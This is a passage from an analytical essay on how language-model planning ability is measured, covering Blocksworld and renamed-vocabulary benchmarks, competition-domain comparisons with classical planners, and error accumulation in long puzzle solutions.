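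Complexity labels describe whole families of problems, and a single benchmark item can be much easier than its family's label suggests. Some Sokoban puzzles are corridors with one box, where the only sensible move is forward. Finding shortest Blocksworld plans is NP-hard, but a child can find one for three blocks. Someone who cites the complexity of planning to excuse a model's failure still has to show that the failed problems were among the hard ones.

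### Height, towers and goal blocks

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Blocksworld problems in which different sources of difficulty grow at different rates, and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on them. The prompt contained the rules in PDDL, one solved example and the new problem. It listed the starting facts in shuffled order, so the model had to work out how the blocks were stacked from statements such as "b7 is on b4" before it could plan.

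The problems have a convenient property, which is that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

T is the set of goal blocks, which must end up in the goal tower, and |T| is their number. The depth of a block b is the number of blocks on top of it. Removing each of those takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. The lowest goal block stays where it is, and every other goal block takes two more actions, one to lift it and one to stack it. For example, if three goal blocks are at depths 2, 0 and 1, clearing the three blocks above them takes 6 actions and stacking two goal blocks takes 4, for a total of 10.

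The formula works because no starting tower contains more than one goal block, so uncovering one never disturbs another. This also removes what makes shortest plans hard to find in general, so a program of a few lines could produce a shortest plan for every one of these problems. Once a solver notices that the towers are independent, little remains of the exponential complexity that Bohnet and colleagues describe the model as bypassing. Noticing this is a real achievement if the model did it during the test and hadn't picked it up from the many discussions of Blocksworld in its training text.

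Another set of problems removes this independence by putting two goal blocks in each starting tower, and it uses an adapted formula for the shortest plan. Building the goal tower means taking a block from every starting tower on two separate occasions, so the solver can't finish with one starting tower before moving to the next.

| Set | What grows | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans | Longest valid plan |
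|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall towers | Height, up to about 1,000 blocks; always 12 towers and one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 619 actions |
| Many goals | Towers and goal blocks together, up to about 200 of each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 766 actions |
| Interleaved goals | Towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 1,122 actions |
| Everything at once | Height, towers and goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 536 actions |

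These counts come from the problem-by-problem results in the paper's appendix. The main text gives Gemini's success rate as about 58% on both the many-goals set and the interleaved set, but the appendix gives 33% and 36%. Both give 21% and 10% as the shares of problems for which Gemini found a shortest plan.

Surprisingly, taller towers did not hurt Gemini's performance. It still found the shortest plan to its target when the prompt described 12 towers of more than 300 blocks each, well over 3,000 blocks in total. Only one tower mattered for reaching the target, and making it taller added more of the same work. The experiment shows less about the number of towers, because no set increased that number while holding both the height and the number of goal blocks fixed.

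Interference between goals did more damage to plan quality. With eight interleaved towers, the shortest plan has 84 actions, and Gemini used 110. In the tall-towers set, it had found shortest plans more than seven times as long. Most of its valid interleaved plans were roughly 20% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues take this to mean that the model has one good strategy for independent towers and uses a wasteful one when the towers depend on each other. That fits these results, though Gemini also found shortest plans for two much larger interleaved problems, one of them with 72 towers and 788 actions.

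The paper also says that nearly all of Gemini's plans were either optimal or failures. That holds for two of the sets but not for the many-goals set, where five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary. One used 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

### The same problems as graphs

Gemini's training data surely included Blocksworld many times, so Bohnet and colleagues also restated the problems as puzzles about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table becomes a root point, each tower becomes a chain of points leading away from the root, and the hand becomes a spare point that can hold one arrow at a time. The four actions become four ways of attaching and detaching the last point in a chain. A valid plan for one version translates directly into a valid plan for the other.

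Gemini solved about as many problems overall in graph form as in the original form, but not the same ones. It solved 14 of the tall-towers problems as graphs, compared with 13 in the original form, 13 of the many-goals problems compared with 14, and 14 compared with 16 when everything grew at once. In that last set, it failed the easiest graph problem, with a 22-action plan, but solved one that needed 1,284 actions, more than twice as many as any Blocksworld problem it solved from the set.

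If Gemini had depended on remembered facts about toy blocks, its performance should have dropped much more on the graph version. But "leaf", "root" and "detach" are ordinary computer science terms, and a reader can infer a good deal from them about what each action does. The graph version therefore tests whether the model needs the story about blocks, which is an easier test than one with meaningless names.

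The switch did not change plan length, the number of choices or computational complexity, yet models solved some problems only before the switch and others only after it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next.

### Sixty seconds for the planners

According to the paper, Gemini outperformed classical planners. LAMA, a well-known planner that looks for any valid plan, solved only 2 of the 48 tall-towers problems, 5 of the 43 many-goals problems, 10 of the 50 interleaved problems and 7 of the 33 in which everything grew. A second planner, which guarantees the shortest plan, solved almost none of the problems.

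Both planners had 60 seconds per problem. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory, and it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld problems, which had up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the same problems, a much smaller lead than in the 60-second comparison. The time limit may not explain the whole change, because the two sets of problems differ and planners often either succeed within seconds or not at all.

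LAMA also beat Gemini on some problems within its one-minute limit. With eight and ten interleaved towers, LAMA found the shortest plans, and Gemini's were at least about a quarter longer. From 12 towers on, Gemini's plans were shorter. LAMA's became much longer than necessary, and eventually it found none.

A general planner is an odd way to measure how hard these problems are. LAMA has no information about Blocksworld beyond the PDDL file, so it has to search through combinations that a specialised program would skip. Its failures show that the problems are hard for that kind of search, but a person with the recipe, enough table space and enough time would find them easy.

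### What a decline can reveal

Models do worse as problems grow, and the shape of the decline might show whether they were working out their answers or recalling them. A model that has a sound method but occasionally slips should fail more often as plans get longer, while still solving some of the longer problems, and a second attempt should often work. A model that recalls similar text should do well on familiar sizes and then drop sharply, even if the next size up takes hardly any more work. A sharp drop can also mean that the model ran out of room to write. In that case, the drop should come at about the same output length, whichever feature of the problem made the output long.

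Gemini's failures on tall towers look mostly like slips. It solved all eight problems with plans of up to 275 actions, failed at 301, then solved five of the next seven, up to 619. Bohnet and colleagues call this a zone of instability. Several of the failed plans had the right number of actions, as an otherwise correct plan with one wrong block would. Across all the sets, the model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per action of the shortest plan, as one would expect if it was going through the problem piece by piece. Its failures past 619 actions look more like a breakdown, since it solved nothing and some of its plans were far too short, such as one with 55 actions where 1,321 were necessary.

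Plan length alone doesn't determine when failures begin. The first failure came on a problem whose shortest plan was 262 actions when goals were interleaved, 301 when towers were tall, and 502 when everything grew at once. Each problem was attempted only once, though, so chance could have shifted any of these numbers considerably.

Even a clear pattern of slips would show only that the model computed this particular plan, which nobody doubts for a random arrangement of thousands of blocks. It would not show where the method came from, since someone who learned long division at school makes the same kinds of occasional mistakes as someone who invented it. Testing whether a model can find a method requires changing what kind of method works, as the interleaved problems do.

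### Taller stacks and familiar fragments

Earlier models' accuracy declined in a way that looks more like the result of recall. One experiment in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* used nearly the simplest possible Blocksworld problems. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The examples in the prompts showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems went up to 20 blocks, which take 38 actions to stack. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the 261 problems when given no examples and 59.3% when given examples that spelled out the method for this kind of stack. Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt.

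The paper concludes that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure, but its results are slightly more favourable to the models. A prompt that taught a general method for any Blocksworld problem raised GPT-4 to 51.3% on the same stacks, nearly as high as the specialised prompt did. It raised Claude 3 Opus to 37.1%, compared with 24.5% for the specialised prompt. General instructions therefore helped the models, although the benefit didn't last as the stacks grew taller.

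Performance declined quite differently on one task in the same paper. GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a list of people had or hadn't flipped it. With examples in the prompt, its accuracy was perfect up to four flips and fell below 90% only at 31. The model did much worse at joining the last letters of a list of words, and its long answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order. So on one task it could follow a procedure well past the sizes that earlier studies had tested, but on another it soon failed to. What separates recall from working things out seems to vary by task as well as by model.

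The paper also tries to rule out accumulated slips as the explanation. Five models, including GPT-4, correctly answered all 118 arithmetic problems in which single digits give a single-digit result, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed on long expressions made up of just such steps. The paper argues that errors can't accumulate if every step is perfect. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the right bracket and copying everything else correctly, and the single-step problems don't test those skills.

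In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for recall more directly. They drew each problem as a computation graph, in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows show which results feed into which. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 to get 34 and writes it in front of the 3 to get 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Its width is roughly how many results the solver must keep in mind at once. A problem can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide, so depth and width can vary separately, as plan length and number of towers can.

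Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had seen but failed almost completely on deeper or wider problems, even when the training examples included every step. They also found that fragments of the computations behind correct answers had occurred in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. When GPT-3 or GPT-4 had to show the steps for multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the steps.

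A right answer after wrong working is good evidence that the model recalled the answer, or at least reached it some way other than through the working it wrote. The finding about fragments is weaker because it is a correlation, and fragments that appear often may also be easier, such as those with many zeros. Both findings concern models from 2023 and earlier, which lacked the training that reasoning models later got. The findings show what recall looks like when it happens, so they are more useful for comparison with later systems than for judging them.

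### Long plans with nothing to decide

*SokoBench*, by Monti and colleagues, uses corridor puzzles to separate length from every other kind of difficulty. The player starts at one end, the goal is at the other, and a single box lies between them. To solve the puzzle, the player only has to keep moving in the same direction the right number of times. The maps covered 20 corridor lengths from 5 to 100 squares, each in four orientations. Three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, tried every map eight times.

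All three models became less accurate as the corridors grew longer, with a marked drop beyond about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to counting errors. A corridor is written as a row of identical symbols, and a model that miscounts them produces a plan that is too long or too short. When models failed, they often repeated the same thought until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

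Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only a little, which supports this diagnosis. The model only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and the planner would then produce the plan. It usually wrote valid PDDL for a corridor of the wrong length. It also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, though orientation makes no difference to a planner and changes only how the map looks as text.

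Gemini produced a 619-action plan in Blocksworld, whereas the corridor needs far fewer actions and no decisions. One obvious difference between the tasks is that every block has its own name, so a solver can follow names from one fact to the next without counting. The corridor lacks the labels that would help a model keep its place. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ.

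Reasoning models fail on these corridors even though the problems are easy by all the usual measures except length. The failures tell us something about how models read maps, but they are weak evidence about planning because there was almost nothing to plan. The grading was also strict, since an answer counted only if it exactly matched the one correct sequence. Monti and colleagues treat the corridors as a sanity check and warn that the results may not carry over to richer problems.

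### Whether difficulty is one scale

All this talk of harder and easier problems assumes that they can be put in a single order. The simplest form of item response theory, known as the Rasch model, makes that assumption exact, because a solver's chance of success depends only on its ability minus the problem's difficulty. Take two problems with difficulties 0 and 2. A solver of ability 1 has a 73% chance on the first and 27% on the second. For a solver of ability 3 the chances are 95% and 73%. Better solvers do better on both, but the order never changes. (This fixed order is also what makes it possible to compare scores across different versions of a test.)

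Which planning problems are hard depends on the solver. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the planner LAMA solved all 45 problems from Miconic, a family about controlling an elevator, but only 15 of 45 from Spanner, in which a worker walks one way down a corridor collecting the tools needed at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of the Miconic problems and all 45 from Spanner. LAMA probably does poorly in Spanner because its estimates ignore facts that become false, so they don't account for the worker being unable to go back for a forgotten tool. A language model can pick up every tool on the way, and Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where plans repeat the same pattern.

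The order of difficulty can also differ between two language models. GPT-5 solved 21 Blocksworld problems and 35 Miconic problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 and 20. A reversal that large would rarely happen by chance.

Questions also rank differently in difficulty on the two abilities that Huang and colleagues at Monash University found, judging single steps and judging what can be reached at all. The study gave 11 models eight types of question, with and without written reasoning. Larger models scored far higher on judging single steps, with a coefficient of +4.34 for the logarithm of model size, but the coefficient for judging what can be reached was only +0.07. Writing out reasoning raised the single-step ability by 1.81 units, which would turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 86%. It lowered the other ability by 0.39 units, which would turn 50% into 40%.

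An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models, helps to locate the second weakness. The model could make some use of a list of reachable facts, meaning those that could ever become true, but was bad at producing one. On questions about which facts were reachable, it scored 57% with ordinary written reasoning and 70% when given the complete list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program.

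On this second scale, questions from problems with longer plans were, if anything, slightly easier, with a correlation of −0.28. A benchmark that raises difficulty only by lengthening plans could therefore miss this weakness altogether. Blocksworld would miss much of it too, because every arrangement of the blocks can be reached from every other.

The evidence for two abilities is reasonable but not overwhelming. When Huang and colleagues tested their analysis on held-out answers, the version with two abilities predicted 86.1% correctly and the version with one predicted 84.7%. Most of the questions asked about parts of planning, so the study doesn't show how much each ability matters for producing a whole plan. All 11 models were small open-weight ones, so the flat line may start to rise in larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 Spanner problems, in which a worker who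 walks past a tool can never return for it. This suggests that the strongest models can recognize to some extent what will stay reachable, though they may have succeeded just by collecting every tool they passed.

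## Renaming the actions and objects

Changing only the names in a planning problem leaves the plan length, the number of legal moves and the computational complexity the same, so none of these can explain a drop in a model's score. The models of 2023 failed almost all renamed problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many of them as problems with the original names.

### One action in three vocabularies

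To rename a problem, a program swaps every name for a new one and uses the new name consistently in the rules, the starting state and the goal. Mystery Blocksworld does this with misleading English words, and another version uses random strings. Here is the action of picking up a block from the table in all three forms:

| | Plain | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up x | Attack x | u64y1a9apusmslxb x |
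| Preconditions | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | Province x; Planet x; Harmony | tv30k33pzoulq16w x; af9tse23ljclsqad x; cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| Becomes true | the hand holds x | Pain x | a46zhwykn6jvbabk x |
| Becomes false | all three preconditions | all three preconditions | all three preconditions |

The idea of renaming actions and objects comes from Mystery, a family of problems in which the planning researcher Drew McDermott disguised a delivery problem. Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld instead so they could compare scores on the disguised and plain problems.

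In Mystery Blocksworld, "a craves b" means that block A is on block B. The six-action plan for the three-block problem becomes "Feast c from a, Succumb c, Attack b, Overcome b from c, Attack a, Overcome a from b." A validator accepts this plan for the same reasons it accepts the original. The wording is needlessly misleading, because "Overcome b from c" puts B on top of C, although "from" suggests taking it off.

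### The argument from approximate retrieval

Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which only checks whether names match. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each of the three vocabularies. Any method that works only from the stated rules should do equally well on all three, because it would search the same states and find the same plans under different labels.

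If a model solves many plain problems but fails the renamed versions, the original words must have contributed to its earlier success, because only the words have changed. The failures can't be due to long plans or entangled goals, since the model handled both in the plain versions.

Retrieval would explain the models' results. The web is full of text in which someone picks a thing up and then puts it down, so after "unstack C from A", a model that continues familiar text may well write "put down C", which is often a sensible next step. With the actions renamed, the same two steps become "Feast c from a" and "Succumb c", and nothing in ordinary English suggests that one follows the other. Kambhampati explains GPT-4's collapse this way in his column for Communications of the ACM.

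The argument is stronger when the prompt includes a translation key. Language models are good at translating, so a model that can solve the plain problems should recover most of its score if the prompt defines "Attack object a" as picking up block A from the table. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a full key and suggested that it translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. It solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 34% when they were written in plain words.

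### Early results on small problems

After testing GPT-3 and two other early models, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that these models might not be reasoning at an abstract level. Once they had results for GPT-4, they went further and attributed its successes on plain problems more to pattern matching than to reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of PlanBench's 600 problems with three to five blocks that each model solved.

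| Model | Worked example in prompt | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 57.6% | 3.1% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-mini | No | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | No | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Among models that answered directly, Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on plain Blocksworld, but none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. A good score on the plain problems didn't predict a good score on the renamed ones. Given one worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 289 plain problems and 8 renamed ones, while GPT-4 solved 206 plain problems and 26 renamed ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no renamed score because its safety filter blocked the prompts as possibly dangerous, presumably over words like "attack" and "pain".

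OpenAI's o1-preview did far better. It solved 224 problems in which the actions had names like "u64y1a9apusmslxb", which is hard to explain as the blending of similar text. The researchers generated these new random strings because Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time and o1 might have seen the old names in training. A longer paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), reports a similar drop in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 plain problems and 52% of the renamed ones.

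These versions differed in format as well as names. The plain prompt describes blocks and a hand in ordinary sentences, while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that each action makes true or false. The random-string prompt uses a third format. The model may also have reached a limit on the length of its reasoning. Its average time per problem rose from 40 seconds in plain words to 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped its hidden reasoning. It also gave up on some problems that have solutions. In a separate test with random strings, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made in plain words.

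### Eight competition domains

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They took eight problem families, or domains, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in total. Some plans had more than 1,000 actions. Each prompt contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

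The models were compared with three classical planners, each given 30 minutes per problem. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is the usual baseline in this research.

| Solver | Plain | Renamed | Share of plain score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
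| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners on the plain problems and came within three problems of the best planner on the renamed set. The planners used far less computing power. Each ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of GPU memory. GPT-4.1's loss of 100% involves only 20 problems. A model can also lose a smaller share than another without solving more problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44 fewer plain problems than GPT-5 but lost a much smaller share of those it solved.

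The totals hide large differences between domains. Each cell below gives the plain score and then the renamed score, out of 45:

| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 34, 31 | 21, 12 | 19, 3 | 29 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25, 18 | 10, 3 | 5, 0 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 15, 14 | 15, 7 | 10, 0 | 22 |
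| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30, 34 | 27, 21 | 16, 9 | 33 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 44, 40 | 38, 33 | 33, 28 | 31 |
| Miconic | Run an elevator | 36, 35 | 35, 28 | 27, 14 | 45 |
| Rovers | Send out planetary rovers | 16, 15 | 14, 10 | 9, 5 | 34 |
| Spanner | Collect tools and tighten nuts | 45, 44 | 45, 38 | 38, 34 | 38 |

DeepSeek-R1 nearly collapsed in Blocksworld but lost only four problems in Spanner. A single label such as "retriever" or "reasoner" fits it poorly.

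### Domains that Gemini recognised

A model can sometimes recognize a planning problem even when its actions and objects have random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. For example, it could tell that an action moving an object across a grid was a Sokoban push. Once it had identified the domain, it could apply a method from its training text, so a high score on renamed problems doesn't rule out recall.

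Gemini's traces never identified the other four domains, and there it lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 problems. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling known domains can't account for all of its ability. Adding up the scores supports them. In the four recognised domains, Gemini went from 104 solved problems to 97, and in the four others from 141 to 134. If recognition had been propping up its renamed score, it should have lost less in the domains it recognised, but it lost seven problems in each group. (A model may also recognise a domain without naming it in its trace.)

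For each of the other two models, more than half of the losses came from the four domains that Gemini recognised. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 50 to 12 in those domains and from 107 to 81 in the rest, while GPT-5 fell from 73 to 43 and from 132 to 109. Perhaps plain names helped these models most in domains that are common in training text. But these domains may also require more careful tracking of where each object is, which is harder with meaningless names.

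### Token limits and lucky runs

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces for renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A model that fails for this reason might have succeeded with a higher limit. Random strings also use up the available tokens faster, because a common word like "clear" is usually one token while "tv30k33pzoulq16w" is several. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) warns that a change in score after renaming may be partly due to how the text splits into tokens, not only to the loss of meaning.

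Some scores rose after the renaming, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30 to 34 in Transport, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 to 41 in Spanner. Meaningless names should not make a problem easier, so at least some of this is probably luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 10 of a domain's 45 problems and always gets the same result on the rest. Its scores on two runs of the same test would then differ by four or more about 12% of the time. With several models and eight domains, we should expect a few such differences. The 10-point rise in Spanner is harder to attribute to luck, and the published scores don't explain it.

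By the same calculation, if Gemini 3.1 Pro had an even chance of solving each of 90 of the 360 problems, its totals on two identical tests would differ by 14 or more about 4% of the time. Its drop of 14 is therefore probably real, but it could be chance. GPT-5's drop of 53 is much too large to be chance.

### The choice of new names

A test that uses only one set of new names can be misleading, because some sets are much harder than others. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, 300 four-block problems in 15 renamed versions. The model solved 96% of the problems with the original names, but between 5% and 47% of the renamed ones, depending on the new names.

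The model did worst when the new words made sense together, such as "plant" and "harvest", or terms from a court case. Unrelated words hurt its performance less. If renaming only removed helpful associations, related words should be no worse than unrelated ones. The difference suggests that the new meanings interfere with applying the rules. People have similar trouble naming the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue.

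When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld, translated the names and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. They did not see it recognise the problem with the other sets of names. But random strings were harder than misleading words for o1-preview, so neither kind of renaming is always the harder test.

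Names chosen to make a model fail can lower its success rate more than random words do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent such names, and used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed problem still had a solution. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 89% with plain names to 56% with random English words and 33% with the adversarial names. The success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44% with random words and 40% with adversarial names. In a simple task about fetching a key and opening a door, random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's score only from 83% to 73%, but the adversarial names lowered it to 14%.

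Changing the names step by step gives a more gradual picture. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing more of the action and fact names with meaningless ones:

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

With only 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 52% to 80% for plain names and 26% to 55% when every name is new. Still, this model, which is not a reasoning model, kept more than half of its score with no meaningful names left. The problems were probably easier than those in PlanBench, because they came from a set in which half the plans had at most four actions and some goals were already true at the start. How far a model's score falls therefore depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as on the model.

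### When the model doesn't have to track the state

Renaming does less harm when the model writes a program to do part of the planning. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs meant to solve every problem in a domain. They also tested the models with meaningful names replaced, so "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". Some of the programs choose an action in each state, and others guide a search by estimating how far a state is from the goal. Without meaningful names, the programs that guide a search did better in three of ten domains and worse in two. The programs that choose actions did better in one domain and worse in two, including Blocksworld, and still solved all 90 problems in three domains.

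These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can use only the meanings of words. But the models had advantages they would not have had when writing plans themselves. The researchers generated 10 programs of each kind per model and kept the one that did best on small training problems. The computer also kept track of the state and blocked illegal actions.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Renaming sharply lowered the scores of models that had to plan in Blocksworld themselves, while models that only had to translate the problem into formal notation for a solver did about as well as before. According to the paper, the drop suggests some memorisation. The stable translation scores suggest that the models could still read the renamed rules, although translating them may require little more than copying each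 unfamiliar word into the right place.

### People and unfamiliar content

The retrieval argument assumes that changing the names would not affect a solver that reasons. Names do affect people, as a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Typically fewer than one person in ten gets this right. Many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

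Now the cards stand for four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 22 and one is 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before.

Psychologists call this a content effect. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared language models with people on several kinds of logic problem, including Wason's, and found that both did better when the content fitted prior beliefs about the world.

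So a model that does worse on renamed problems may still be reasoning. The comparison with people leaves some doubt, because some psychologists explain the bar version by saying that people remember how drinking rules work, which is a kind of retrieval. But the human results do show that we can't infer that no reasoning took place just because familiar words helped, since the same people reason well in other situations.

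A defender of the retrieval argument can reply that people tend to give a quick wrong answer to Wason's puzzle. A planning problem, on this view, states every rule, so a patient person could write "on top of" next to "craves" and work through it as usual. That seems plausible, but the 50 people who took the Blocksworld test saw only plain problems, so their 78% score doesn't show how people would do on Mystery Blocksworld.

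### A collapse and a modest drop

Content effects explain a modest drop in score more easily than a drop to near zero, although people's scores can also drop very sharply, as Wason's puzzle shows. Testing whether help with the renamed words restores the score distinguishes the explanations better than the size of the drop does.

If the strange words had been the only obstacle, a translation key should have brought GPT-4 close to its score with the original wording, but it reached only 10%. The near-total collapse of the early models' scores is therefore good evidence that their success depended heavily on familiar wording. It is stronger evidence that their reasoning was narrow than that they had none, because even a few correct plans in an unfamiliar vocabulary need an explanation. GPT-4 also answered without the long reasoning traces of later models, so it may not have had enough steps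 to translate and plan at once.

Help with the names had a quite different effect on DeepSeek-R1. Obadinma and Zhu asked it to work out what the adversarial names meant, and it recovered most of the meanings from the rules. When they rewrote the problems with its translations, it planned well again, even where the original names had made it fail. The clearest results come from a simple task of finding an object in a grid, and recovering the meanings was somewhat harder in Blocksworld. The model could translate the names and plan with the translations, but it did not reliably combine the two when it had to plan with the adversarial names directly. Its drop in performance is better evidence that it is unreliable under interference than that it cannot plan from rules.

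GPT-5 and o1-preview seem to depend partly on familiar words. Their scores drop when the words are renamed, but stay too high for a solver that depends on those words entirely. Setting chance aside, the share of its plain score that a model loses is roughly an upper limit on how much recall tied to those words contributed, because interference and longer text also lower the renamed score. GPT-5 lost about 26% of its plain score on the competition problems, and o1-preview lost 46% on Mystery Blocksworld.

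The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is under 6%, so recall tied to familiar words can explain very little of its success. The model may still recognise a problem by its structure and recall a method for it, as it could in Blocksworld. The 134 renamed problems it solved in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner are stronger evidence that it can plan from the stated rules, because the names could not have given it the method and its traces show no sign that it drew on a known puzzle.

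## Long answers and errors that add up

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple kept the rules and wording of four puzzles the same and made the puzzles bigger until every model failed. The answers can run to hundreds or thousands of moves, and one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A model might therefore fail because it has no method, because it reaches its output limit, or because it makes one mistake while following a good method.

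### Apple's four puzzles

The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat. Checker Jumping starts with n red checkers at the left of a row, n blue ones at the right, and one empty square between them. The two colours must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour into it. It can't move back, so a bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 3 for one checker of each colour and 24 for four.

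The researchers compared models that write reasoning traces with closely related models that don't. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, whose traces are hidden. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator replayed the moves to find the first illegal one.

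On the smallest puzzles, the models without traces did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models scored higher on medium-sized puzzles. Past a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models' scores began to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. On Checker Jumping, their scores collapsed at only four checkers of each colour.

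Two further results persuaded Shojaee and colleagues that the puzzles had exposed a limit on reasoning. First, the reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles grew but began to shorten near the point of collapse, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Second, giving the models a solution method did not help on either Checker Jumping or the Tower of Hanoi, and they still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

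The two methods were different, however. The Tower of Hanoi method is the usual three-part recipe. It determines every move, though a model following it must keep track of which smaller towers are unfinished. The Checker Jumping method is only a search procedure, in which the model tries a legal move, continues from there, and backs up when stuck. A model following it would still have to find the solution. The Checker Jumping result therefore doesn't show that models fail when they only have to carry out known steps.

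### Running out of room, or stopping early

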